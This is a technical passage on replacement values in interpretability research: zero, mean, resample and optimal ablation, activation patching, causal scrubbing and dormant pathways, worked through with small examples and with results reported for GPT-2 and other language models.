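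An experimenter could also forbid the generator from returning the original word. This removes the factor 1 − p₀, but the generator can still return synonyms. Excluding every word that indicates the label, as Basu and Chakraborty do, also rules out many of the synonyms. However, the resulting text is less typical of reviews, because reviews express opinions.

The right compromise depends on the question, as in the dispute over marginal and conditional replacement. A low score for a predictable word correctly shows that the word adds little to the rest of the text, but not whether the classifier uses it. Reporting p₀ beside each score would show whether a small effect came from the classifier or from the generator putting the word back.

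## Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values for ablated activations

Replacement values cause the same difficulty inside a network. BERT has a mask token for a missing word, but language models normally have no equivalent for a missing attention head. When experimenters ablate a component, they have to replace its output with some other vector. Their usual choices correspond to standard ways of filling in missing data.

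| Ablation | Replacement value | Counterpart in imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Filling in a constant |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of inputs | Mean imputation |
| Resample | The component's value on a randomly chosen input | Hot deck with a random donor |
| Optimal | The constant that disturbs the model's outputs least | No close counterpart |

Optimal ablation has no close counterpart in missing-data statistics because it chooses a replacement value based on how it affects the output rather than how closely it resembles the missing value.

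### Zero and mean ablation

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that zeroing a component is therefore equivalent to deleting it. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a constant.

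Deleting a component can remove more than information about the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on input x:

a(x) = μ + δ(x).

Zero ablation removes both the mean and the deviation δ(x), while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Suppose a component outputs 5 on every input and the network returns this value as its output. The squared error is 25 under zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation. Both figures are correct because the network's output depends on the constant, which carries no information about the input.

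Zero and mean ablation should agree when μ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested this by ablating the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical phenomena. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, average activations were almost exactly zero, and the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations often differ significantly from zero. Evidence that zero ablation is harmless in Llama therefore does not apply to GPT-2, the subject of much ablation research.

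Other comparisons suggest that the methods often agree on which components matter most, but agree less closely on how much they matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of questions. *Beyond Importance* (2026) examined factual recall in GPT-2. The first MLP layer, a block that processes each word position separately, ranked highest whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another prompt, but the size of the contrasts between methods depended on the replacement.

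Differences in effect size matter when researchers apply a fixed cut-off. García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2 for single tasks, starting from the last layer and deleting every component whose ablation changed the outputs by less than a threshold. One task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, such as the "O" in "CEO". With zero ablation, they could make the model at most about 20% smaller without a large loss of accuracy, and the results varied between runs. With mean ablation, they made it 33% smaller, keeping all the MLP layers but only 2 of the 144 attention heads. The pruned model still answered every validation prompt correctly. They suggest that zeros are more likely to push later components off-distribution.

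A mean can also identify an input by accident. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) averaged activations separately at each word position, over prompts of different lengths. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation. They avoided this by pooling the later positions.

### Why added noise is different

Some experimenters add random noise to an activation instead of replacing it, which Li and Janson call partial ablation. This is closer to measurement error than to missing data, because the noisy activation still depends on the true value.

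The best-known example is causal tracing, a method for finding the components a model uses to recall a fact. The experimenter adds noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores one component at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. In the version Li and Janson tested on GPT-2-XL, the noise in each coordinate had three times the standard deviation of the word vectors.

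By a rough calculation, this noise mainly disrupts the network and removes very little information about the word. Each vector has 1,600 coordinates. If we measure every coordinate in units of its own standard deviation, two typical word vectors are √(2 × 1,600) ≈ 57 units apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in any one direction. The distance is therefore about 19 times the standard deviation of the noise, so anyone with a list of the original vectors could almost always work out which word the noise was added to.

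Li and Janson compared noise with a fitted constant. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% on intact prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then restored attention layers at the last word of the prompt, five neighbouring layers at a time. The best group recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which may be unimportant, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. They had fitted the constant to maximise recovery, which partly explains its higher peak but not its lower average in layers 15 to 23.

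### The argument for optimal ablation

Li and Janson begin by asking how well a model could perform a task without a given component a. Let f(x, v) be the output on input x when the component takes the value v instead of its usual value a(x). The average cost of using the same v on every input is

G(v) = E[loss(f(X, v), f(X))],

where the loss measures the distance from the model's original output. The average loss under any ablation method is its loss gap. The argument has four premises:

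1. **Performance means agreement with the original model.** The aim is to explain what the model does, including its mistakes, so the loss compares the ablated output with f(x) and not with the correct answer.
2. **Only the component changes.** Later components recompute their outputs from the new value, but every weight stays the same. Otherwise the test would describe a different model.
3. **The replacement contains no information about the input.** Its value must be statistically independent of X. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify.
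4. **The smallest loss gap is the relevant one.** If two methods both remove all the information but one does more damage, the loss of information cannot explain the extra damage.

The fourth premise relies on a distinction between two kinds of harm. **Deletion** is the loss of information that the model would have used. **Spoofing** is the insertion of misleading information, which may make the model treat x as a different input or conflict with information from the other components.

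Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that receives one of two inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It normally gives the right label a probability of 1. If it responded sensibly to the loss of the component, it would give each label a probability of ½, and the KL divergence from its original output would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. Spoofing can therefore occur even with a value that the component often takes.

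Optimal ablation uses the constant v* that minimises G(v). The proof that no total ablation has a smaller gap is short:

1. A total ablation draws its replacement V independently of X. Once V = v, the inputs still have their usual distribution, so the expected loss is G(v).
2. The loss gap is therefore E[G(V)], an average of G over the possible replacements.
3. An average cannot be smaller than the minimum, so E[G(V)] ≥ G(v*).

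The first step fails if V depends on the input, so the theorem does not cover partial ablation.

In practice, Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent, which does not guarantee the best possible constant. The mean is already optimal if the loss is squared error and the output is a linear function of a, with coefficients independent of a. Mean and optimal ablation differ because most of a network is not linear.

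### Results on GPT-2

Li and Janson tested six kinds of ablation on indirect-object identification. In this task, GPT-2 small should complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn. For comparison, they used counterfactual ablation, which copies the activation from a matched prompt with different names. The table omits a variant of mean ablation that gave similar results to the ordinary mean.

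| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, a well-chosen constant avoids almost 90% of the damage that zeros cause. Li and Janson attribute all of this extra damage to spoofing. They consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier measures because a matched prompt is less likely to introduce contradictions. They count the correlation of 0.907 as evidence in favour of optimal ablation.

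The correlation shows only that the two methods rank components similarly. The gaps are also close in size for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap, so a minority of components must have much larger counterfactual gaps. These are probably the components that carry the names, since inserting another name is a strong form of spoofing.

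The same pattern appeared when Li and Janson ablated everything outside a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a task. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss gap 32% below the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% below the best under mean ablation and 88% below the best under resampling. Optimal ablation also agreed better with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. On indirect-object identification, an automatic search under optimal ablation reduced the loss gap by only 29% when it used no more connections than the hand-made circuit. Under the other methods, smaller circuits reduced the gap by 84% to 85%. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing had made good circuits look bad. However, fitting constants also gives an incorrect circuit more freedom to match the model's behavior.

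### Does a fitted constant still measure the original model?

The fourth premise is that the smallest gap is the best estimate of the effect of deletion. This would be true if inserted information could only harm the network, but a fitted constant may also help it in ways that never occur in normal operation.

Suppose two components, a and b, have the same value on every real input, either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The network outputs b if a exceeds 10 and outputs a otherwise, so on real inputs it always outputs a. But if the experimenter fixes a at 11, the network outputs b, which equals the original value of a, so the output is still always right. The optimal gap is therefore zero, and a appears unimportant.

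Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But the amount of redundancy in a network has to be measured, and they expect a lot of it in networks trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Dropout would train a network to treat zero as a missing value, much as training on masked text prepares a model for missing words, but it would also spread each computation over more components.

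A constant can also contain information about the task without containing any about the individual input. Suppose a head detects that the next word should be a name and adds a signal that favours names. Every prompt in the indirect-object task needs this signal, so a constant can supply it, and the head will appear unimportant. The mean over the same prompts would also contain the signal, whereas zero ablation would remove it. With a fitted constant or a task mean, a component's measured importance therefore depends on the chosen set of prompts.

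The optimal gap is too large if every possible constant passes some false information to the rest of the network, as Li and Janson concede, and too small if the constant activates a route that the original network did not use. The gap shows how well the network can perform with a constant in place of the component, which can differ from how much it originally relied on the component.

Restricting the search to the component's normal range would exclude some unnatural solutions. In the example with a and b, the range from −1 to 1 rules out 11. The best remaining constant is 0, and its squared error of 1 shows that a matters. Testing the constant on new prompts, as Li and Janson did for causal tracing, guards against overfitting but would not expose the switch to b, because the switch works equally well on every prompt.

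### The MIB benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared replacement values as part of a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. They estimated each connection's importance with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of an ablation, and then tested circuits of many sizes. The score in the first three rows measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. The last row is for a network that the researchers built with a known circuit, and the score is the AUROC for identifying that circuit's connections, so 1 is best.

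| Test | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification, GPT-2 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Indirect-object identification, Qwen-2.5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Qwen-2.5 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Network with a known circuit (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Optimal constants were clearly better than means in only one test. Counterfactual values were best in the first three tests, but Mueller and colleagues had expected this because the evaluation also used counterfactual ablation. When they knew the correct circuit, counterfactual values did slightly worse than means and optimal constants.

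These results are weak evidence against optimal ablation because the benchmark changed the method. Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants to the correct answers, not to the model's own outputs, which departs from the first premise. To save computation, they also fitted the constants before searching for circuits, whereas Li and Janson fitted both together. The gradient approximation may have further reduced any advantage, since it treats the effect of each replacement as linear. A practical objection remains, because Mueller and colleagues report that optimal ablation becomes intractable as models grow, and they give no results for it on the larger Gemma and Llama models.

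### Two examples with squared error

Two small networks show why no replacement value is best for every purpose. In both, a is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first network outputs a², as in the earlier example of mean ablation. The second outputs ab, where b is another component that always equals a. Both networks therefore output 1 on every real input. The table shows the average squared error after ablating a.

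| Replacement for a | Output a² | Output ab, with b = a |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean (both 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 1 |
| Drawn conditionally on the other component | 0 | 0 |

The first network's output depends only on the size of a, which never changes. Resampling may reverse the sign of a, but the output stays at 1. The optimal constant, 1 or −1, also leaves the output unchanged. Only zero and mean ablation cause an error, because both set a to 0, a value it never takes. Conditional replacement is the same as resampling here because there is no other component to condition on.

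In the second network, replacing a with a constant v changes the output to vb. The average squared error is 1 + v², which is smallest at v = 0. Resampling a gives the right sign half the time, with no error, and the wrong sign otherwise, with a squared error of (1 − (−1))² = 4, so the average is 2. In Li and Janson's terms, half of this error comes from deletion and half from spoofing, since real inputs never combine a = 1 with b = −1.

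Conditional replacement restores the missing value of a from b, so the error is zero even though the network multiplies by a. As with a predictable word, this shows only that a adds no information to the rest.

### Activations that determine one another

The second example is typical of real networks. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. Conditional replacement can fail even when the relationship is imperfect. Suppose a and b are standardised and jointly normal with a correlation of 0.99, and the network outputs a. Resampling a gives an average squared error of 2. Drawing a from its conditional distribution given b gives 2 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.04, which is 98% smaller, even though the output depends only on a.

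Conditional replacement removes nothing if it conditions on the full input. A network with fixed weights and no randomness computes every activation from the input, so given the full input, an activation can take only its original value. Conditional replacement is therefore meaningful only if the experimenter limits what it conditions on. One way to do this is to use counterfactual donors, which match the input in some respects and differ in others.

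Determinism also weakens the usual objection to off-distribution values. If the other neurons determine a neuron's value, almost any change creates a combination of values that is new to the network. Li and Janson conclude that researchers should ask whether the new value misleads later components. In the a² example, changing 1 to −1 does no harm because both values have the same square.

### Choosing different components for each input

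Ablating the same components on every input is an MCAR rule, so it cannot encode. This holds even if the experimenter used data to choose the components, provided the test uses new inputs. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, combined the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits into one fixed set, and ablated that set on 200 other prompts.

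Their results also show how much circuits can vary between inputs. When each circuit contained the top 10% of attention heads and MLP layers, the fixed set covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's own circuit. For individual neurons, the median was 3.9%. This variation may reflect real differences in processing or errors in the importance scores. In either case, if a test used each prompt's own set of neurons, the removal pattern could carry a great deal of information.

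Such patterns can affect a network's output even if the network has not learned what they mean. For example, a network could output h + u + w, where h is 1 or −1 depending on the input, u is always 1, and w is always −1. The output then equals h. If a selection rule keeps only u when h = 1 and only w when h = −1, and sets everything else to zero, the output is still correct on every input, although u and w contain no information about the input. The rule, which is MNAR in Rubin's terms, encodes the answer in its choice between them.

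Combining the circuits reveals the fault, because the output is always 0 if the experimenter keeps both u and w on every input and ablates only h. This example follows from the definition of encoding. No published experiment appears to have measured how much information leaks this way from circuits or sparse features chosen separately for each input, but several papers raise closely related problems.

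De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, describe a "hindsight bias" that arises when removals are chosen separately for each example. They trained a network to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. The network was more than 99% accurate, which requires counting both the 8s and the 1s. Yet for every sequence, an exhaustive search found a single digit that was enough to preserve the answer.

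Their remedy, DiffMask, trains simple classifiers on the whole dataset to predict from the network's internal states what can be discarded. Using the layer after the network has processed the question, DiffMask kept all the 8s and 1s and discarded the other digits. This prevents the excessive removal, but the classifiers still have access to the values they mask, so the rule can still be MNAR. Li and Janson make this objection to a later method of the same kind, arguing that its output still depends on the masked values and that it does not achieve total ablation.

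*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses a stricter test. It divides a network's weights into many simple pieces and trains a small function for each piece to predict its importance on the current input, from 0 to 1. The prediction depends on the piece's own activation, so this rule can also be MNAR. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, rather than simply deleting the unimportant pieces, and trains the system to preserve the original output.

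Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, explain why deleting all the unimportant pieces together is too weak a test. Two pieces may cancel each other, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged, while removing only one changes it. They therefore require the output to stay the same under every combination of full and partial removals, and they search for the combination that changes it most.

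In the network with h, u and w, the rule keeps u and deletes h and w when h = 1. Because h and w cancel, deleting both gives an error of 0 and does not reveal the problem. If the experimenter instead multiplies h and w by independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the average squared error is 1/6. The error is largest, at 1, when one is removed completely and the other is kept.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the 2026 method to a language model with 67 million parameters. On average, it marked 205 of about 10,000 active pieces as important at each word position. Prediction loss rose from 2.71 in the original model to 2.84 with random partial removals, and to 2.94 when they kept only the pieces with an importance above zero. A search for damaging combinations produced a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160, so the decomposition was far from fully robust. A damaging combination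 can also work by spoofing, so this result does not prove that the removal patterns leaked information. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete robustness may not be desirable.

A more direct test would keep each input's removal pattern but set every kept component to its average over all inputs. The output could then vary only with the pattern, so any agreement with the original outputs would have to come from leakage. In the example, u and w already equal their averages, so the output would still match h every time. However, the test would miss patterns that are informative only in combination with the kept values, as in the three-coin example.

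## Activation patching and the choice of donor input

Zero, mean and optimal ablation replace a component's value with the same value on every input. Activation patching instead copies the value from the model's run on a donor input, which the experimenter usually chooses to resemble the current input. As with ablation, replacing the same component on every input rules out encoding, so the difficulties come from the donor.

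### Patching in two directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the method with two prompts. The clean prompt x is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a language model completes with "Paris". The corrupted prompt x′ is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations of the chosen component, a(x) and a(x′).
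2. Run the model on one prompt again, but give the component its stored activation from the other prompt. Later components recompute their outputs from the new value.
3. Compare the result with the ordinary run on the same prompt.

**Denoising** copies the clean value into the corrupted run. If "Rome" changes to "Paris", the clean value was enough to restore the clean answer in that run. **Noising** copies the corrupted value into the clean run. If "Paris" becomes less likely, the answer depended on the clean value. With f(x, v) for the output on prompt x when the component takes the value v, the two effects are

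denoising: f(x′, a(x)) − f(x′, a(x′))

noising: f(x, a(x)) − f(x, a(x′)).

The output f is often the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for two possible answers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that some researchers call activation patching "causal tracing" or an "interchange intervention".

### What a matched donor leaves in place

This is hot-deck imputation with a matched donor. The Colosseum prompt shares the words "The" and "is in" with the Eiffel Tower prompt but names a different landmark.

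Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) matched their donors more strictly in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, a study of what language models do when a program's code conflicts with its comments or names. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs: a consistent version, one with a misleading cue (such as "odd" instead of "even"), and one with altered code. Every change kept the number of tokens the same, so each position in one prompt had a counterpart in the others. They patched in both directions in four models. When a model had to predict a program's output, the patches with the largest effects were at the altered words in early layers, then at a few intermediate tokens, and near the end of the prompt in later layers.

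Matching the donor input to the original prompt makes the patched state more plausible, because the inserted value conflicts with the rest of the prompt only on the chosen contrast. But as Li and Janson point out, the replacement value then depends on the input, so the method is not a total ablation and may reveal useful information.

For example, a component might signal that the next word should be a city. Its value would be much the same on both landmark prompts, so patching it would change little even if the model needed the signal. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns that patching misses critical parts whose activations differ across pairs of prompts but not within each pair.

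A donor can preserve all the information about the input. Suppose each prompt contains two names, and its donor contains the same names in the opposite order. Anyone who knows this rule can work out the original order from the donor. The patch reverses the information instead of removing it, so a large effect may come mostly from spoofing. Drawing unrelated names at random removes more information, but also changes more of the network's state.

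### Causal scrubbing

An experimenter can also use a hypothesis to determine which donors are acceptable. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which activations one can swap without changing the network's behaviour. If a component only detects whether a number is even, its activation for 8 should work equally well when the input is 6.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally describes a procedure in which the experimenter replaces the signal on every connection in the network. The donor is a random input for connections outside the proposed circuit, while for those inside it the donor is chosen at random from inputs that, under the hypothesis, give the receiving component the same value as the original input does. The replacement is therefore marginal outside the circuit and conditional inside it, where the hypothesis determines what to condition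 on.

Suppose the component actually detects whether a number is divisible by 4, and the network's answer depends on this. Replacing its activation for 8 with the one for 6 would then change the answer, and the hypothesis about even numbers would fail.

Passing a causal scrubbing test is weaker evidence than failing one. A hypothesis that puts every input in its own group always passes, because each input can only be its own donor. Two more informative hypotheses can also both receive a perfect score. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses an example in which two explanations have the same input-output behaviour but describe different internal steps. Exchanging values within the groups of either explanation changes nothing, so causal scrubbing cannot distinguish them.

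*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports, however, that its circuits did not fully pass this test, and that even one of the test's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

### From a restored answer to a claim about a component

If patching one attention head changes "Rome" to "Paris", it is tempting to conclude that the head carries the information about the landmark. This conclusion depends on four premises:

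1. The experimenter has fully specified the intervention and the measure of its effect.
2. The network could reach the patched state on a real input, or the difference does not matter.
3. The effect of the head does not depend on the state of the other components.
4. The patch works through a pathway that the network uses on ordinary inputs.

The first premise is the easiest to satisfy, since the experimenter can compute each potential outcome of a patch once the donor, location and direction are stated, but researchers often leave some of these choices implicit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) summarises recent evidence that results depend on the replacement value, the measure of the output and the reference distribution. In one experiment by Makelov and colleagues, the effect of a patch looked substantial or negligible depending on the measure.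 The patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases.

### States the network does not normally reach

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled form of ablation, because every inserted value occurs naturally. But the combination of inserted and original values may still be unnatural, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves geometrically. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and its natural states for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the natural state (1, 0) and the second from the natural state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. With enough patches, some combination will fall outside the natural states whatever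 shape they fill, unless that shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

They also measured divergence from the natural distribution for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing a state from a small number of learned features, and exchanging values within a learned subspace. All three produced divergent states.

Such divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, for instance because they use only the sign of a coordinate that the patch moves from 5 to 2. To show when divergence is harmful, Grant and colleagues built a small classifier with three hidden units, which outputs "A" if any of them is active. The third unit is inactive on every natural input. They added the average difference between classes A and B to two B states, and the classifier then labelled both as A. In the first case, only the third unit was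 active, so the result provides no evidence about how the network normally recognises A. In the second case, the change worked through a unit that real A inputs also use. Two patches can therefore produce the same answer even if only one of them works through the network's normal mechanism.

A patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the first patched state still produces "A", but a context signal too weak to affect a natural state switches the answer to a third class, "C". Testing a patch on one kind of prompt would miss this.

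Grant and colleagues partly address this by training the subspace method to keep patched states close to averages of natural states with the intended values. On artificial data, this reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. They note that a smaller distance does not guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways.

### Interactions with other components

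A mediator is a variable that transmits part of a cause's effect. A second mediator often influences both the first one and the outcome. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that analysts then cannot identify the natural effect through the first mediator from ordinary data without further assumptions, even if they observe the second. In a network, the experimenter can run every combination of prompt and component value, so identification is not a problem. But a component's effect may still depend on the values of the other components.

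Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising and denoising differ by exactly this dependence:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, although Judea Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for the denoising effect. To see how the two effects can differ, let a be the component and b the rest of the network, with both equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

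| Output | Denoising effect of a | Noising effect of a | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the output requires both parts, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but corrupting one destroys it. If either part is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, and corrupting one has no effect. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will therefore detect parts that play one of these roles and miss those that play the other.

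Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the interaction is at most the product of how much the component's activation differs between the two prompts, how much the other activations differ, and the maximum curvature of the computation that follows. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts are similar and zero when the computation is linear. In 99 of 129 artificial networks from a benchmark collection, it was practically zero for every component, so a patching method can do well on such networks without being reliable on real ones.

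To measure the consequences, they ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each effect. They ran every patch exactly, without the gradient approximation that attribution patching uses. In a grammar task where the donor changed one word from singular to plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. In indirect-object identification, where the model must name the person who receives something, the correlation was 0.919 when the donor swapped the names and 0.509 when the donor contained three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with the three-name donor was 0.15.

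The head that copies the correct name most strongly ranked 1st under denoising, with an effect of 2.575, but 12th under noising, with an effect of 0.294. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them did under denoising. The donor contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads in the corrupted run gives it nothing to detect.

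Choosing closer donors does not solve this. When the donor only swaps the names, noising and denoising largely agree, but four of those nine heads fall outside the top 26 under noising. Both prompts contain a repeated name, so they no longer differ in the way that revealed these heads.

Components also interact when the experimenter patches several at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. Noising the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, and noising all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than noising the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit therefore help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised.

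This complicates tests that keep a circuit and replace everything else, because the kept components must work with altered inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this change "context distortion". They compared pairs of equally large circuits and counted how often the standard score ranked the worse circuit higher, meaning the one that reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. This happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits from four automatic search methods, depending on the method. They also altered a published circuit for comparing years and scored the variants. The worse circuit ranked higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values were resampled and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

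Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed the preference in 96 of 100 cases. This supports the proposed explanation, although the cases had been chosen for their persistence. The comparison between resampling and zeros is less fair, because resampling was always used to decide which circuit was better.

### Dormant pathways

Researchers often patch one direction in a component's activation instead of the whole activation, since a network may store a feature as a combination of many neurons. Makelov and colleagues show how such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the network does not use. Their smallest example has three hidden units and simply returns its input:

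x → (x, 0, x) → 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose the current input is 1, the donor is 5, and the experimenter patches only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The donor's state (5, 0, 5) exceeds the current state (1, 0, 1) by 4 in h₁ and 0 in h₂. The patch spreads this difference evenly over both units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the stored input, although h₃ has not changed.

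Patching h₁ and h₂ completely would expose the fault. The state would become (5, 0, 1) and the output would stay at 1, even though this wider patch includes the direction that seemed to carry the information.

A similar pattern appeared in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used indirect-object prompts whose donors had the two names in the opposite order, and trained a direction to make the model prefer the wrong name. They did this once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant and once in the residual stream after that layer. A fall of more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

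| What the patch replaced | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One trained direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of this direction that can affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One trained direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |

In the MLP layer, patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, but removing the part of that direction that cannot affect later layers eliminated most of this effect. In the residual stream, patching the whole activation and patching the trained direction both had large effects.

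Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" for these results. They apply the test in the third row of the table to h₃ in the small network, which everyone agrees is the working unit. With the same inputs, patching only the part of h₃ that the test keeps gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly classify h₃ as an illusion. They also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, since their own studies often achieve about 85%.

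The first objection shows that this test is unreliable by itself, but it does not explain why patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the preference for the correct name. One explanation is that the layer contains two signals that cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically equivalent to their account, but consider it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. They also concede that, in the small network, the labels "dormant" and "working" depend on the choice of coordinates. The wider patch is therefore a useful check, but a null result has two possible interpretations.

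The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing facts in language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* describes a finding by Peter Hase and others that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights, so such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

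### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Patching and ablation can give opposite answers even when components do not interact and no pathway is dormant. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses a model in which several components, called carriers, add to a score:

s(x) = s₀(x) + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

Here αᵢ(x) is the activation of carrier i, and βᵢ is its fixed effect on the score. The network answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. Suppose the current input is x_B and the experimenter replaces αᵢ(x_B) with a value v. Every other term stays the same, so the score changes by

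βᵢ(v − αᵢ(x_B)).

Patching from x_A sets v = αᵢ(x_A), which changes the score by βᵢ(αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B)). Ablation sets v = 0, which changes the score by −βᵢαᵢ(x_B). Patching therefore measures the effect of the difference in the carrier's value between the two inputs, while ablation measures the effect of its value on x_B alone.

Suppose s₀ = 0 and there are two carriers, each with β = 1 and an activation of 2 on x_A and −0.5 on x_B. The score is then 4 on x_A and −1 on x_B.

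| Intervention on x_B | Change in score | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one carrier from x_A | +2.5 | 1.5 | A |
| Set one carrier to zero | +0.5 | −0.5 | B |
| Set one carrier to its mean over both inputs, 0.75 | +1.25 | 0.25 | A |

Patching either carrier changes the answer, but zeroing either one does not. An experimenter who used only one of these methods would judge each carrier decisive with patching or dispensable with zero ablation. Mean ablation also changes the answer here because it moves the carrier halfway to its value on x_A.

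The result also depends on the direction of patching. Patching one carrier from x_B into x_A lowers the score by the same 2.5, but only from 4 to 1.5, so the answer stays "A". Zeroing can also change the score when patching doesn't. If a carrier has the value −3 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, while zeroing it raises the score by 3.

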